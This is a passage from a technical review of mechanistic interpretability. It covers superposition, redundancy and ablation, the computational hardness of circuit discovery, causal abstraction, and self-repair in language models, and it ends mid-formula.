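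Deleting a neuron means setting one of the two numbers in *h* to zero. The table gives the readings for A, B and C, after the ReLU, when one feature is active at strength 1.

| Active feature | Both neurons working | Neuron 1 deleted | Neuron 2 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 1, 0 | 0, ¾, 0 | 0, ¼, ¼ |
| C | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, ¾ | 0, ¼, ¼ |

Without neuron 1, the network loses A and reads B and C too weakly. Without neuron 2, it cannot distinguish B from C. Rotating the triangle by a quarter turn leaves the intact network's readings unchanged but swaps the two neurons' roles in the table. No rotation gives each feature its own neuron, because three directions in a plane cannot all be perpendicular to each other.

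A network with this interference can still have a lower error than one that avoids it by leaving out a feature. Suppose each feature is independently on, at strength 1, with probability *p*, and otherwise off. A network that gives A and B a neuron each and leaves out C has an average squared error of *p*. The triangle's is 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³. When each feature is on 5 per cent of the time, the triangle's error is about 0.004, compared with 0.05 for the other network. The triangle has the lower error as long as each feature is on less than about 46 per cent of the time.

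Interference also makes features harder to find with a probe. Shi and colleagues describe two features that share a single neuron, one raising its activation and the other lowering it. A readout with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly if they are rare enough, but the best linear readout never explains more than half of the variation in either. A linear probe can therefore do badly even when the information is present.

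### How many directions fit

The three directions in the plane overlap by a half, but many more directions can fit with smaller overlaps when there are more neurons. Take vectors with *n* entries, each +1/√*n* or −1/√*n* at random, so that every vector has length 1. By a standard inequality, the dot product of two such vectors exceeds ε in size with probability at most 2*e*^(−*n*ε²/2). A set of *N* vectors contains fewer than *N*²/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair overlaps by more than ε is below *N*²*e*^(−*n*ε²/2). This bound is no more than 1 as long as

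*N* ≤ *e*^(*n*ε²/4),

so a set of that many nearly perpendicular directions must exist. The number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

In GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream, the formula guarantees about 32 million directions if overlaps of up to 0.3 are allowed, and about 2,200 if the limit is 0.2. At a limit of 0.1 it guarantees only 6, fewer than the 768 exactly perpendicular directions the space already has. Other constructions may do better, but the exponential growth helps only when the overlaps can be fairly large or the network is very wide.

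Small overlaps also add up. If ten other features are active and each overlaps by 0.3 with the one we want to read, the interference can be three times as large as the signal. Keeping each overlap below ε/*k* is enough to keep the total below ε with *k* features active. By the formula above, this requires about 4*k*² ln *m*/ε² dimensions for *m* features. For a million features, with ten active and ε = 1/2, that is about 22,000 dimensions, nearly 30 times the width of GPT-2 small.

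Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved that for any linear readout, the width must grow almost as fast as *k*². For a readout that solves an optimization problem for each input, the width needs to grow only in proportion to *k*. Both theorems leave out constant factors and cover the worst combination of active features, so they do not give the capacity of any actual model.

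Garg and colleagues also show that the direction a network uses to write a feature can differ from the best direction for reading it. For example, the features "cat" and "happy" can have overlapping directions and still be perfectly readable if the probe for each is perpendicular to the direction of the other. A researcher may therefore need one direction to detect "cat" and a different one to add it to the model's activations.

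### Computing with shared neurons

A network also has to combine features, for example by detecting when two are active together. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) constructs a one-layer network that approximately computes the AND of every pair of *m* features. The number of neurons grows only as *m*^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors, even when the input features are in superposition.

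Shi and colleagues describe the simplest version, in which each feature has its own input. Each neuron connects to a random selection of the features and has a constant of −1, so it fires only when at least two of its features are active. To read the AND of a particular pair, one averages the neurons that connect to both.

Suppose there are 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, and each neuron connects to each feature with probability one in ten. Each neuron then connects to about 100 features and contributes to about 4,950 pairs, while each of the 499,500 pairs shares about 100 neurons. If just two features are active, the reading for that pair is 1. For a pair containing only one of the active features, about a tenth of the neurons also connect to the other active feature, so the reading is about 0.1. For all other pairs, it is about 0.01. A threshold of one half gives the right answer every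 time. Deleting one neuron slightly shifts the readings of thousands of pairs but changes none of the answers.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) derives a limit on how much work neurons can share in this way by counting parameters. If a single network design can compute any ordered list of *M* ANDs, depending on how its parameters are set, it needs a different setting for each of the *M*! orders in which the same ANDs can appear. The parameters must therefore hold at least log₂(*M*!) bits, or about 8,500 bits for a thousand ANDs. A network with *n* neurons per layer has about *n*² weights per layer. If the number of layers and the precision of each weight are fixed, it can compute at most on the order of *n*²/log *n* features, even though it could store exponentially many.

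Adler and Shavit also give a construction that comes close to this limit. Their theorem applies to a design that must be able to handle any list, so a network that computes only one list can be smaller. Hänni and colleagues' network computes all pairs in a fixed order, so it can use fewer neurons without contradicting the theorem.

Sharing also makes errors occur together. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how wide a layer with random feature directions must be for a set of threshold units to read every pairwise AND from it. With *k* of *m* features active, and ln *k* negligible beside ln *m*, a width of about 2*k* ln *m* is enough to make every output correct with high probability. Making the expected number of errors approach zero takes twice that width. Many ANDs use the same feature, so a rare bad reading can spoil many of them at once, which raises the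 average number of errors without making failures common. Both widths grow with *k* rather than *k*² because they allow failures on rare inputs and rare choices of directions.

### What training actually produces

These constructions don't show what an ordinary trained network does. Evidence on that comes mostly from small networks, and the results depend on the training objective. As Shi and colleagues report, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. When they penalized squared error, the network handled half the features and dropped the rest. When they used the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors much more heavily, the network shared its neurons among all the features, with each feature using 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron serving 10 to 12 features. An earlier experiment by Braun and colleagues (2025) seemed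 to show a similar network computing more functions than it had neurons, but Bhagat and colleagues (2026) found that its advantage disappeared when they removed an unintended mixing of the inputs from the task.

The amount of sharing also depends on the network's width. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) reports that narrow toy networks represent some features and drop others, even when all features have the same statistics. As the width increases, the network represents more features until it represents them all.

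Some of the sharing may not come from training. *Compressed Computation* (2025) trained a toy network on pairwise ANDs and found that each answer came from a dense combination of neurons. Freezing the first layer at random values produced a similar pattern. Hänni and colleagues also proved that suitable random networks make all pairwise ANDs readable. So even if a probe can read "French and formal" from a language model's activations, the model may never have learned to compute that combination and may not use it.

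Applying the theorems to language models requires further assumptions. The theorems assume that the features are given, that each one is a direction, and that few are active at once. Nobody has a complete list of a language model's features. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that some quantities lie along curves and that some concepts occupy several dimensions. They also cite work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which neurons came to respond to several features even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own, so such neurons are not proof of superposition.

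The best evidence from large models for the analogy is indirect. Liu and colleagues (2025) predicted that in toy models with strong superposition, error would fall in proportion to 1/width, an exponent of 1. In open language models, they measured an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. Interference could explain this result, but so could other things that improve with width.

### Two parts under OR and AND

The network of 10,000 neurons could lose any one neuron and still produce every answer, because about 99 others did the same job. The simplest case of such redundancy has two parts, P and Q, and an output that is either present or absent. Under OR, either part is enough to produce the output, while AND requires both.

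As in activation patching, an experimenter can remove parts from a normal run or restore them to a corrupted run in which neither part works.

| Intervention | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Remove P alone, or Q alone | Output survives | Output disappears |
| Remove both | Output disappears | Output disappears |
| Restore P alone, or Q alone | Output returns | Output stays absent |
| Restore both | Output returns | Output returns |

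Under OR, removing P and Q one at a time makes both look idle, while restoring them one at a time makes each look fully responsible. Under AND, the results are reversed, because an OR fails only when both P and Q fail and so behaves like an AND when described in terms of failures. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) calls removing parts noising and restoring them denoising.

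Running both tests distinguishes these two arrangements but can miss others entirely. Suppose there are three parts and any two of them are enough. Removing one leaves two, so the output remains. Restoring one to a corrupted run provides only one of the two needed, so the output stays absent. Neither test shows an effect for any of the three parts, although together the parts produce the output. More generally, if any *t* of *n* parts are enough, removing one part has an effect only when *t* = *n*, and restoring one has an effect only when *t* = 1.

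Redundancy also affects searches that remove connections one at a time and keep only those that seem to matter. Under OR, such a search removes whichever part it tests first and keeps the other, so it can return either P or Q alone. Either one reproduces the output perfectly. Makou and colleagues give redundant paths as one reason these searches find different circuits for the same behaviour.

These results follow from the definitions of OR and AND alone. Applying them to a real model requires assumptions, because attention heads usually contribute by degrees rather than being either present or absent, and later components may change what they do when an earlier one is missing (self-repair).

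### Why an average hides the arrangement

Since a part's measured importance depends on which other parts are working, one might average over all the possibilities. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, does this. To compute it, one starts with no parts working, adds them one at a time in some order, and records how much the output rises when each part joins. A part's Shapley value is the average rise in output when it joins, taken over all possible orders.

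Two parts can be added in only two orders. Under OR, the first part added raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Under AND, the first adds nothing and the second raises the output to 1. Either way, each part is first in one order and second in the other, so P and Q each receive one half. They would also receive one half if each added half the output regardless of the other.

A different formula for sharing the credit would not help. P and Q are interchangeable in all three arrangements, so a fair formula must score them equally, and if the scores must add up to the total output of 1, each is one half. Despite these identical scores, removing P would leave the output unchanged under OR, reduce it to zero under AND, and halve it if the contributions add.

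A separate measure of interaction distinguishes them. It equals the output with both parts working, minus the output with P alone, minus the output with Q alone, plus the output with neither. The result is −1 for OR, +1 for AND and 0 for simple addition. With only two parts, these four outputs cover every possible combination.

### Counting the combinations

Each of *n* parts can be working or removed, so there are 2*ⁿ* combinations. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads have 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³. Testing them all on a single prompt, at a billion combinations per second, would take about 7 × 10²⁶ years, even without including the model's neurons.

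If nothing is known about how the heads interact, only testing every combination is guaranteed to be enough, because the output could behave differently on any combination left out. Researchers can estimate Shapley values from a random sample of orders, but even exact values don't show the arrangement. Proofs that certain searches are computationally hard address whether a cleverer method could avoid testing every combination.

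Assumptions about how heads interact can greatly reduce the number of measurements needed. If heads interact only in pairs, the effect of removing any combination of 144 heads on a prompt can be calculated from 10,441 measurements: one with no heads removed, 144 with one removed and 10,296 with two removed. This calculation can fail when any one of three heads is enough to produce the answer. Removing one or two of them has no effect, so the calculated effect of removing all three is also zero, but the model would actually lose the answer.

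## Mathematical results on uniqueness and on the cost of searching

A network with six parts has only 64 combinations of working and removed parts, so researchers can test them all, but the results may still fit more than one explanation. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. If all we know about two numbers is that they add up to 10, we can't identify them, however accurately we know the sum. Similarly, an explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the researchers' tests.

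### Five minimal circuits in a network of six parts

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes a toy network small enough to work through by hand. It takes two inputs, *x₁* and *x₂*, each 0 or 1. Six components compute one bit each, and the output is the XOR of the six bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1.

| Component | What it computes |
|---|---|
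| *v₁* | *x₂* |
| *v₂* and *v₃* | *x₁* |
| *v₄* and *v₅* | *x₁* XOR *x₂* |
| *v₆* | *x₂* XOR *x₂*, which is always 0 |

The two copies of *x₁* cancel, as do the two copies of *x₁* XOR *x₂*, so the output always equals *x₂*. Removing a component means setting its bit to 0. Of the 64 possible sets of components, 16 give the right output on all four inputs when everything else is removed. In 11 of these circuits, one or more components can still be removed without changing the output. The other five are *v₁* alone and the four pairs that combine *v₂* or *v₃* with *v₄* or *v₅*.

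The circuit *v₁* copies the second input. A pair such as *v₂* and *v₄* mixes the first input into the second and then removes it. These are different procedures, and each reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly. The intact network computes all six bits every time, so the smaller size of *v₁* is a weak reason to prefer it. Ablation gives no reason to prefer *v₁* either, since removing any one of the first five components from the intact network changes the output.

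### Starting from circuits or from algorithms

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Maniu and colleagues did the same kind of enumeration on small MLPs that had learned logic gates such as XOR. They listed every candidate explanation, using two strategies common in interpretability research.

The first strategy is to find a circuit and then work out what it computes. Several circuits reproduced the same gate perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. Multiple interpretations can arise because a neuron's activation is a continuous number, while logic gates use only 0 and 1. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.9 when exactly one is 1, and 2 when both are 1. The neuron computes OR if activations above 0.5 count as 1, and AND if the cutoff is 1.5.

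The second strategy is to start from an algorithm and look for neurons that carry it out. XOR has many formulas with different intermediate steps. For example, "A or B, but not both" requires computing A OR B and A AND B, while "A without B, or B without A" requires computing A AND NOT B and B AND NOT A. An experimenter can swap activations between runs to test whether some group of neurons plays the role of each intermediate value. Méloux and colleagues tried 56 XOR formulas and found valid mappings for four. One algorithm could also match the network in more than one place.

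The tests ruled out 52 of the 56 formulas, but four still passed. A gate with two inputs has only four cases to test. Harder tasks have more cases but also many more candidates, so these counts can't be carried over to large networks. Circuit searches in language models also give unstable results, though.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

Méloux and colleagues could list every candidate because their networks were tiny. Complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, can show whether larger networks allow a shortcut. In an early result on biological circuits, *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) proved that finding the smallest set of neurons that can produce a behaviour on their own is PSPACE-hard. That makes it at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with limited memory and unlimited time.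 This holds even if each neuron has only a few connections.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses the problem for MLPs, treating each neuron as a component. It expresses what interpretability researchers look for as precise queries. The table shows how hard the main queries are to answer when the behaviour of interest is the output on given inputs.

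| Query | What it asks for | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | At most *k* neurons that give the same output on their own | NP-complete |
| Ablation | At most *k* neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete |
| Clamping | At most *k* neurons that change the output when fixed at a chosen value | NP-complete |
| Patching | At most *k* neurons whose activations, pasted from one input's run into others, bring that input's output with them | NP-complete |
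| Necessary circuit | At most *k* neurons that include a member of every sufficient circuit | NP-hard |
| Robustness | Whether the output survives the removal of any *k* neurons from a given set | coNP-complete, but manageable if the set is small |
| Quasi-minimal circuit | A sufficient circuit of any size, with one neuron known to be essential to it | Easy |
| Gnostic neurons | At least *k* neurons that respond strongly to every input in one group and to none in another | Easy |

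For an NP-complete problem, a proposed answer is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones. For a coNP-complete problem, a "no" answer is quick to check. For example, to check a claim that robustness fails, one need only remove the combination of neurons that is supposed to change the output and see whether it does.

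Finding a small circuit that matches the network on every possible input is harder still. Checking a proposed circuit on one input takes a single run, but a network with 100 binary input units has 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, so even checking a proposal may be infeasible. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the every-input problem belongs to a complexity class that theorists believe lies above NP. They think this partly explains why a circuit can do well on a set of test prompts and then fail on others.

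Counting the sufficient circuits is also intractable, so a researcher who has found one has no quick general way to learn how many others exist or whether hers is unique.

Approximation doesn't help in general. Some of the hard queries ask for the smallest sufficient circuit, or the smallest set of neurons to ablate, clamp or patch. Adolfi and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm for these queries can guarantee an answer within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or one as close to it as the researcher likes in percentage terms. They also rule out three kinds of probabilistic method, such as fast algorithms that are right with high probability. These results depend on standard assumptions, such as that P and NP are different.

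Some hard problems become manageable when one quantity stays small. If the work grows like 2ᵏ × n, searching for k = 10 neurons among the n = 36,864 in GPT-2 small takes about 38 million steps, while trying every group of ten would take about 10³⁹. Adolfi and colleagues give evidence that no method with the first kind of growth exists for finding sufficient circuits, even when the circuit, the number of layers, the numbers of input and output neurons and the sizes of the weights are all small. Shallow networks are therefore not necessarily easy to search.

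Robustness is easier to check. If a researcher suspects that 20 particular neurons compensate for one another, she can test all of their roughly one million (2²⁰) combinations on a given input. This is feasible even if the rest of the network is large.

A quasi-minimal circuit is easy to find because it only has to contain one component whose removal breaks it. If neurons are removed one at a time, in any order, the output is right at the start and wrong once all are gone, so at some point removing one more neuron must turn a right output into a wrong one. Binary search finds such a point in about 16 tests for GPT-2 small's neurons. When the components of the six-part network are taken in order from *v₁* to *v₆*, this procedure returns the whole network, including *v₆*, which does nothing, and identifies *v₁* as essential.

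Adolfi and colleagues think this explains some of the mixed results of automated circuit discovery. A widely used method by Conmy and colleagues (2023) tests components one at a time and removes those whose removal has little effect. It runs too fast to be a general solution to the hard problems, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which may contain many unneeded components. Adolfi and colleagues leave open how hard it is to find a circuit of any size with no unneeded components.

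### What the worst case implies

These are all worst-case results. To prove that a query is hard, one encodes a known hard problem in a network's weights, so that any fast method for answering the query would also solve that problem quickly. This rules out an efficient algorithm that works on every possible network, but training may not produce the networks on which an algorithm would fail.

Satisfiability, the best-known NP-complete problem, shows how much easier practical instances can be than the worst case. It asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true, and engineers routinely solve very large instances with programs called solvers. Several of the circuit queries are also NP-complete, so one can translate them into satisfiability problems and use the same solvers. Nobody knows whether the solvers would handle the translated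 problems well, and the translation doesn't work for the version of the query that covers all inputs.

Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have structure that makes circuits easier to find. They say the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because existing methods often disagree with each other and find unfaithful circuits. But methods would also disagree if a network contained several equally good circuits that were all easy to find, so their disagreement is weak evidence that the search is hard.

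The theorems also treat individual neurons as the components, so they apply to neuron-level searches in a transformer's MLPs but are less informative about searches over whole attention heads.

### Circuits with guarantees

Hadad and colleagues accept the computation that the search requires and try to get certainty about the circuit. Researchers usually test a circuit on a sample of inputs, but a circuit that passes may fail on a slightly different input. Hadad and colleagues instead use a verifier, a program that proves statements about every input in a continuous region. They join the full network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then use the verifier to try to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance.

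They compared this with sampling on four image datasets, finding 100 circuits for each dataset. The components were neurons for the handwritten digits and convolutional filters, which are small pattern detectors, for the rest.

| Images | Sampled circuits that held across the region | Average size, sampled and certified | Average time, sampled and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 0.31 s and 612 s |
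| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 0.23 s and 2,971 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 0.11 s and 991 s |
| Runway views (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 0.01 s and 180 s |

All the certified circuits held, and they were only slightly larger than the sampled ones. But certifying a circuit of about 19 filters took about 50 minutes. The networks were small image classifiers of the kind used in verification competitions, and Hadad and colleagues say that current verifiers are still limited for state-of-the-art models. The guarantee also covers only small regions around chosen images.

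A second set of guarantees concerns circuit size. Removing components one at a time can stop while the circuit could still be smaller. In the toy network, the circuit of *v₁*, *v₂* and *v₃* fails if it loses any one component, yet it works if it loses *v₂* and *v₃* together. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. They also give conditions that ensure this property, one of which is that every mixture of activations from different inputs must also be produced by some single input. The toy network doesn't meet this demanding condition, because *v₂* and *v₃* agree on every input and a mixture can make them differ.

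One way to find the smallest circuit is to look for blocking sets, which are groups of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. The smallest set with a member in every blocking set is a smallest circuit. Using only the blocking sets of up to three components gives a lower limit on the circuit's size. Some of the circuits found with this method matched the limit, which proves that no smaller ones exist. There can be more than one smallest circuit. For example, when two parts P and Q are combined by OR, either part alone is a smallest circuit.

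### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a formal account of when a network implements an algorithm. Roughly, changing an intermediate value in the algorithm must have the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding activations in the network.

In one task, the input is two pairs of items, and the answer is "yes" if the items match in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm computes *L*, whether the first pair matches, and *R*, whether the second does, and then compares them. For the items A, A, B, C, *L* is true and *R* is false, so the answer is "no". For D, E, F, F, *L* is false. If we paste this value of *L* into the first run, both values are false and the answer becomes "yes". The experimenter makes the same swap in the network, using the activations that supposedly hold *L*, and checks whether its answer also becomes "yes". Interchange intervention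 accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

The experimenter also needs an alignment map, which specifies how the activations encode the algorithm's values. The two neurons in the earlier example have activations *s* + *t* and *s* − *t*. In one run, *s* = 3 and *t* = 1, so the activations are 4 and 2. In another, *s* = 5 and *t* = 2, so they are 7 and 3. To swap only *s* into the first run, the experimenter converts the activations to *s* and *t*, replaces 3 with 5, and converts back, which gives 6 and 4. Copying either neuron's activation directly would change both *s* and *t*. The map in this example is linear. Distributed alignment search, a popular method by Geiger and colleagues, learns such maps from data.

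The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any reversible map is allowed within each layer, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs it, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
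- At every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that leads to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

Roughly, if every input produces distinct activations, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from them, look up what the algorithm would do, and produce activations that lead to the required output. The experimenter then credits the network with a computation that the map performs. Sutter and colleagues show that the second assumption almost surely holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. The third assumption can fail in theory but seems to hold in practice.

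Their experiments also included networks that couldn't do the task, which the theorem doesn't cover. On the four-item task, non-linear maps reached over 80 per cent accuracy on a network with random weights. They also tested the Pythia language models on sentences such as "Ann and Bob met, and Bob gave a mango to", where the answer is "Ann". The algorithm used one intermediate value, the order in which the names appear. Non-linear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters.

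These maps relied partly on memorisation, as their accuracy was low when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. Testing on new cases can therefore expose some empty matches, although the theorem concerns only whether a map exists, not whether anyone could learn one that generalises.

The theorem no longer applies if only linear maps are allowed, but that restriction assumes that the network stores each value along straight directions in its activations. This is a hypothesis, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some concepts don't fit it. If a network stored *L* along a curve, a search with linear maps could miss it. The choice of map also affects where a value seems to be stored. With linear maps, accuracy on the four-item task fell sharply in the third layer for two of the algorithms, so their values seemed easier to find in earlier layers. With non-linear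 maps, the difference between layers disappeared.

Some evidence favours linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance during training, while the most complex maps were nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that linear maps are preferable but say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps were also sometimes more accurate than the network itself, so they too may be learning part of the task.

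### Looking for uniqueness one level up

One response to these results is that explanations needn't be unique. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may be good enough if it predicts what a network does and shows how to change it. Another response is that researchers have been looking for uniqueness at the wrong level. In Marr's example, a cash register and a child with a pencil can follow the same algorithm. Similarly, several circuits for one behaviour are not a problem if they all carry out the same algorithm.

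The best example is modular addition, which is addition on a clock face: on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a small transformer that had learned to add modulo 113. It turned each number into angles and scored each possible answer *c* to *a* + *b* by adding up terms of the form

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

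for a few values of *k*, called frequencies. Every term equals 1 for the right answer. With *k* = 1, an answer that is off by one still gets 0.998, but with *k* = 40 it gets −0.61, so a few frequencies together pick out the right answer. Networks trained from different random starts can use different frequencies, and their weights then look quite different.

Zhong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that some networks also combine the angles differently. The "Clock" method multiplies coordinates to add the two angles. The "Pizza" method adds the two positions on the circle as vectors, which gives a vector pointing halfway between them. For 9 and 5 on a 12-hour clock, this vector points to 7, and doubling 7 gives 14, which is 2 on the clock. But 9 and 3 are on opposite sides, so their vectors cancel, and the network has to rely on other frequencies for that pair.

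McCracken and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that these are versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. In the exact theorem, the remainders after division by 3 and by 4 determine any number from 0 to 11. For example, 9 + 5 is 14, which leaves a remainder of 2 after either division. The only number from 0 to 11 with those remainders is 2, so the answer modulo 12 is 2. In the networks, each group of neurons with the same frequency narrows down the answer in a similar but approximate way, and the groups together leave one answer.

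This is a gain because one description now covers networks that seemed unrelated. But the description omits how each group combines the two numbers, so it doesn't explain why a Pizza network's signal weakens for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The description "it adds modulo 113" would apply to even more networks, but it would explain even less about how they work.

Counting explanations at this level also requires a rule for when two of them are the same. One proposal treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Under this rule, the four pairs in the toy network count as one interpretation, since they all mix in the first input and take it out again. The circuit *v₁* remains separate, because a network consisting only of *v₁* copies its input without mixing anything. The five minimal circuits therefore reduce to two algorithms,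 and the tests still give no reason to prefer either. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues still applies at this level, because it is about algorithms.

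## Experiments that remove parts of trained networks

Nobody can test every combination of parts in a full-sized network, so researchers usually remove one part, or one chosen group, and measure how much worse the network performs. Many networks work almost as well after losing a part that seemed central, but some language models stop producing sensible text after losing one weight out of billions.

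### Selective units in image classifiers

A unit that responds to pictures of cats and to little else looks like the part of an image classifier that recognises cats. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether such units matter more than others. They measured a unit's selectivity as

(*μ*_max − *μ*_rest) / (*μ*_max + *μ*_rest),

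where *μ*_max is its average activation on the class that activates it most and *μ*_rest its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 6 on cats and 2 on everything else scores 0.5. One that responds only to cats scores 1. They then removed units one at a time and recorded how much the network's error grew.

In a small network trained on handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity hardly predicted how much damage removing it did. The rank correlation was 0.095, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In a network trained on small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage, although almost all of this effect came from the early layers. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, removing selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

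Overall accuracy can hide the effect of removing a unit. If a unit mattered for only one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, removing it could lower overall accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point, even if the network then misclassified every picture in that class. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) measured accuracy class by class and found that some units do matter for particular classes. It also removed random directions, each a mixture of many units. The units were more specialised than these mixtures, but removing either had only a slightly different effect on overall accuracy.

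Redundancy can also hide a unit's role. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cites an experiment in which selectivity looked useless when units were removed one at a time but beneficial when many were removed together. Ablation also can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units, because it tests only the network that training produced. Leavitt and Morcos therefore penalised selectivity during training. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), their networks didn't need selective units, and learning them sometimes made performance worse.

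How much damage a network tolerates depends on its training too. Morcos and colleagues removed units in random order until none were left. Networks trained on shuffled labels, which they could only memorise, lost accuracy after fewer removals than networks trained on true labels. Dropout is a training method that switches off a random share of the units at each step. It protected the memorising networks only until the share of units removed roughly matched the share switched off in training.

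### The Hydra effect

Language models trained without dropout can also withstand the loss of a part, because later parts compensate for it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named this after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. They studied a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of".

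McGrath and colleagues measured a layer's importance in two ways. The layer's *direct effect* is what its own output adds to the score of the model's top answer, here "baseball". The final vector is a sum of contributions, so each can be scored separately if the number by which the model divides the vector just before scoring is held fixed. The layer's *total effect* is the change in that score when the layer is ablated and everything after it recomputes. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because later layers lose an input they were using.

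To see why, they compared the direct effects of all layers before and after an ablation:

1. Run the prompt normally and record every layer's direct effect.
2. Replace the output of one attention layer, such as layer 18, at the last position with its output on a different prompt. Let the later layers recompute.
3. Record the direct effects again, repeat with replacements from 15 prompts in all, and average.

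In the examples shown, the ablated layer's direct effect fell to about zero, as intended, and the attention in layer 20 raised the same answer's score more than it had before. The other attention layers barely changed. Many late MLP blocks, which lower the score of the leading answer in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation.

Suppose layer 18 adds 3 points to "baseball". After the ablation, a later attention layer adds 1.4 points more than before and the MLP blocks subtract 0.7 points less. The score then falls by 0.9 instead of 3, so the model has recovered 70 per cent of the loss. (These numbers are invented, but 70 per cent is about what McGrath and colleagues measured in the middle layers.)

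When a later attention layer compensates for the ablated one, the model has another way to reach the answer. When an MLP block compensates by subtracting less, there may be no other way, because the block was cancelling part of layer 18's contribution and now has less to cancel. Attention did more of the compensating when the ablated layer was early, while MLP blocks did almost all of it when layer 23 was ablated.

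Wang and colleagues had earlier seen "backup heads" in GPT-2 small and suspected that dropout had caused them. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause, though it may have contributed in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training steps sometimes damage a layer by accident, which would favour networks that can cope with such damage, but they call this a conjecture.

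### Self-repair in single heads

Removing a whole attention layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated individual heads, using a million tokens of the text on which Pythia-1B was trained. They ran similar tests on other models, including GPT-2 and Llama. For the correct next token, they defined

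self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE.

A logit is a token's score, Δlogit is its change after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied so much that Rushing and Nanda chose not to summarize it as one percentage. Two heads in Pythia-410M, for example, showed clear repair on average, but on some tokens the later parts of the model did almost nothing to compensate, and on others they overcompensated, so the correct token scored higher without the head. Ablating a head on only a handful of prompts could therefore give a misleading estimate of its effect.

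Even heads in the last layer showed self-repair, which is odd because no later layer exists to do the repairing. In the Pythia models, the attention heads and the MLP block of a layer work side by side on the same input, so the only thing after a last-layer head is the final normalisation, which divides the vector by a measure of its size. Removing a head that points the same way as the rest of the vector makes the vector smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. If *S* is the divisor before the ablation and *S′* the divisor after it,

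Δlogit = (*S*/*S′* − 1) × logit + (*S*/*S′*) × ΔDE.

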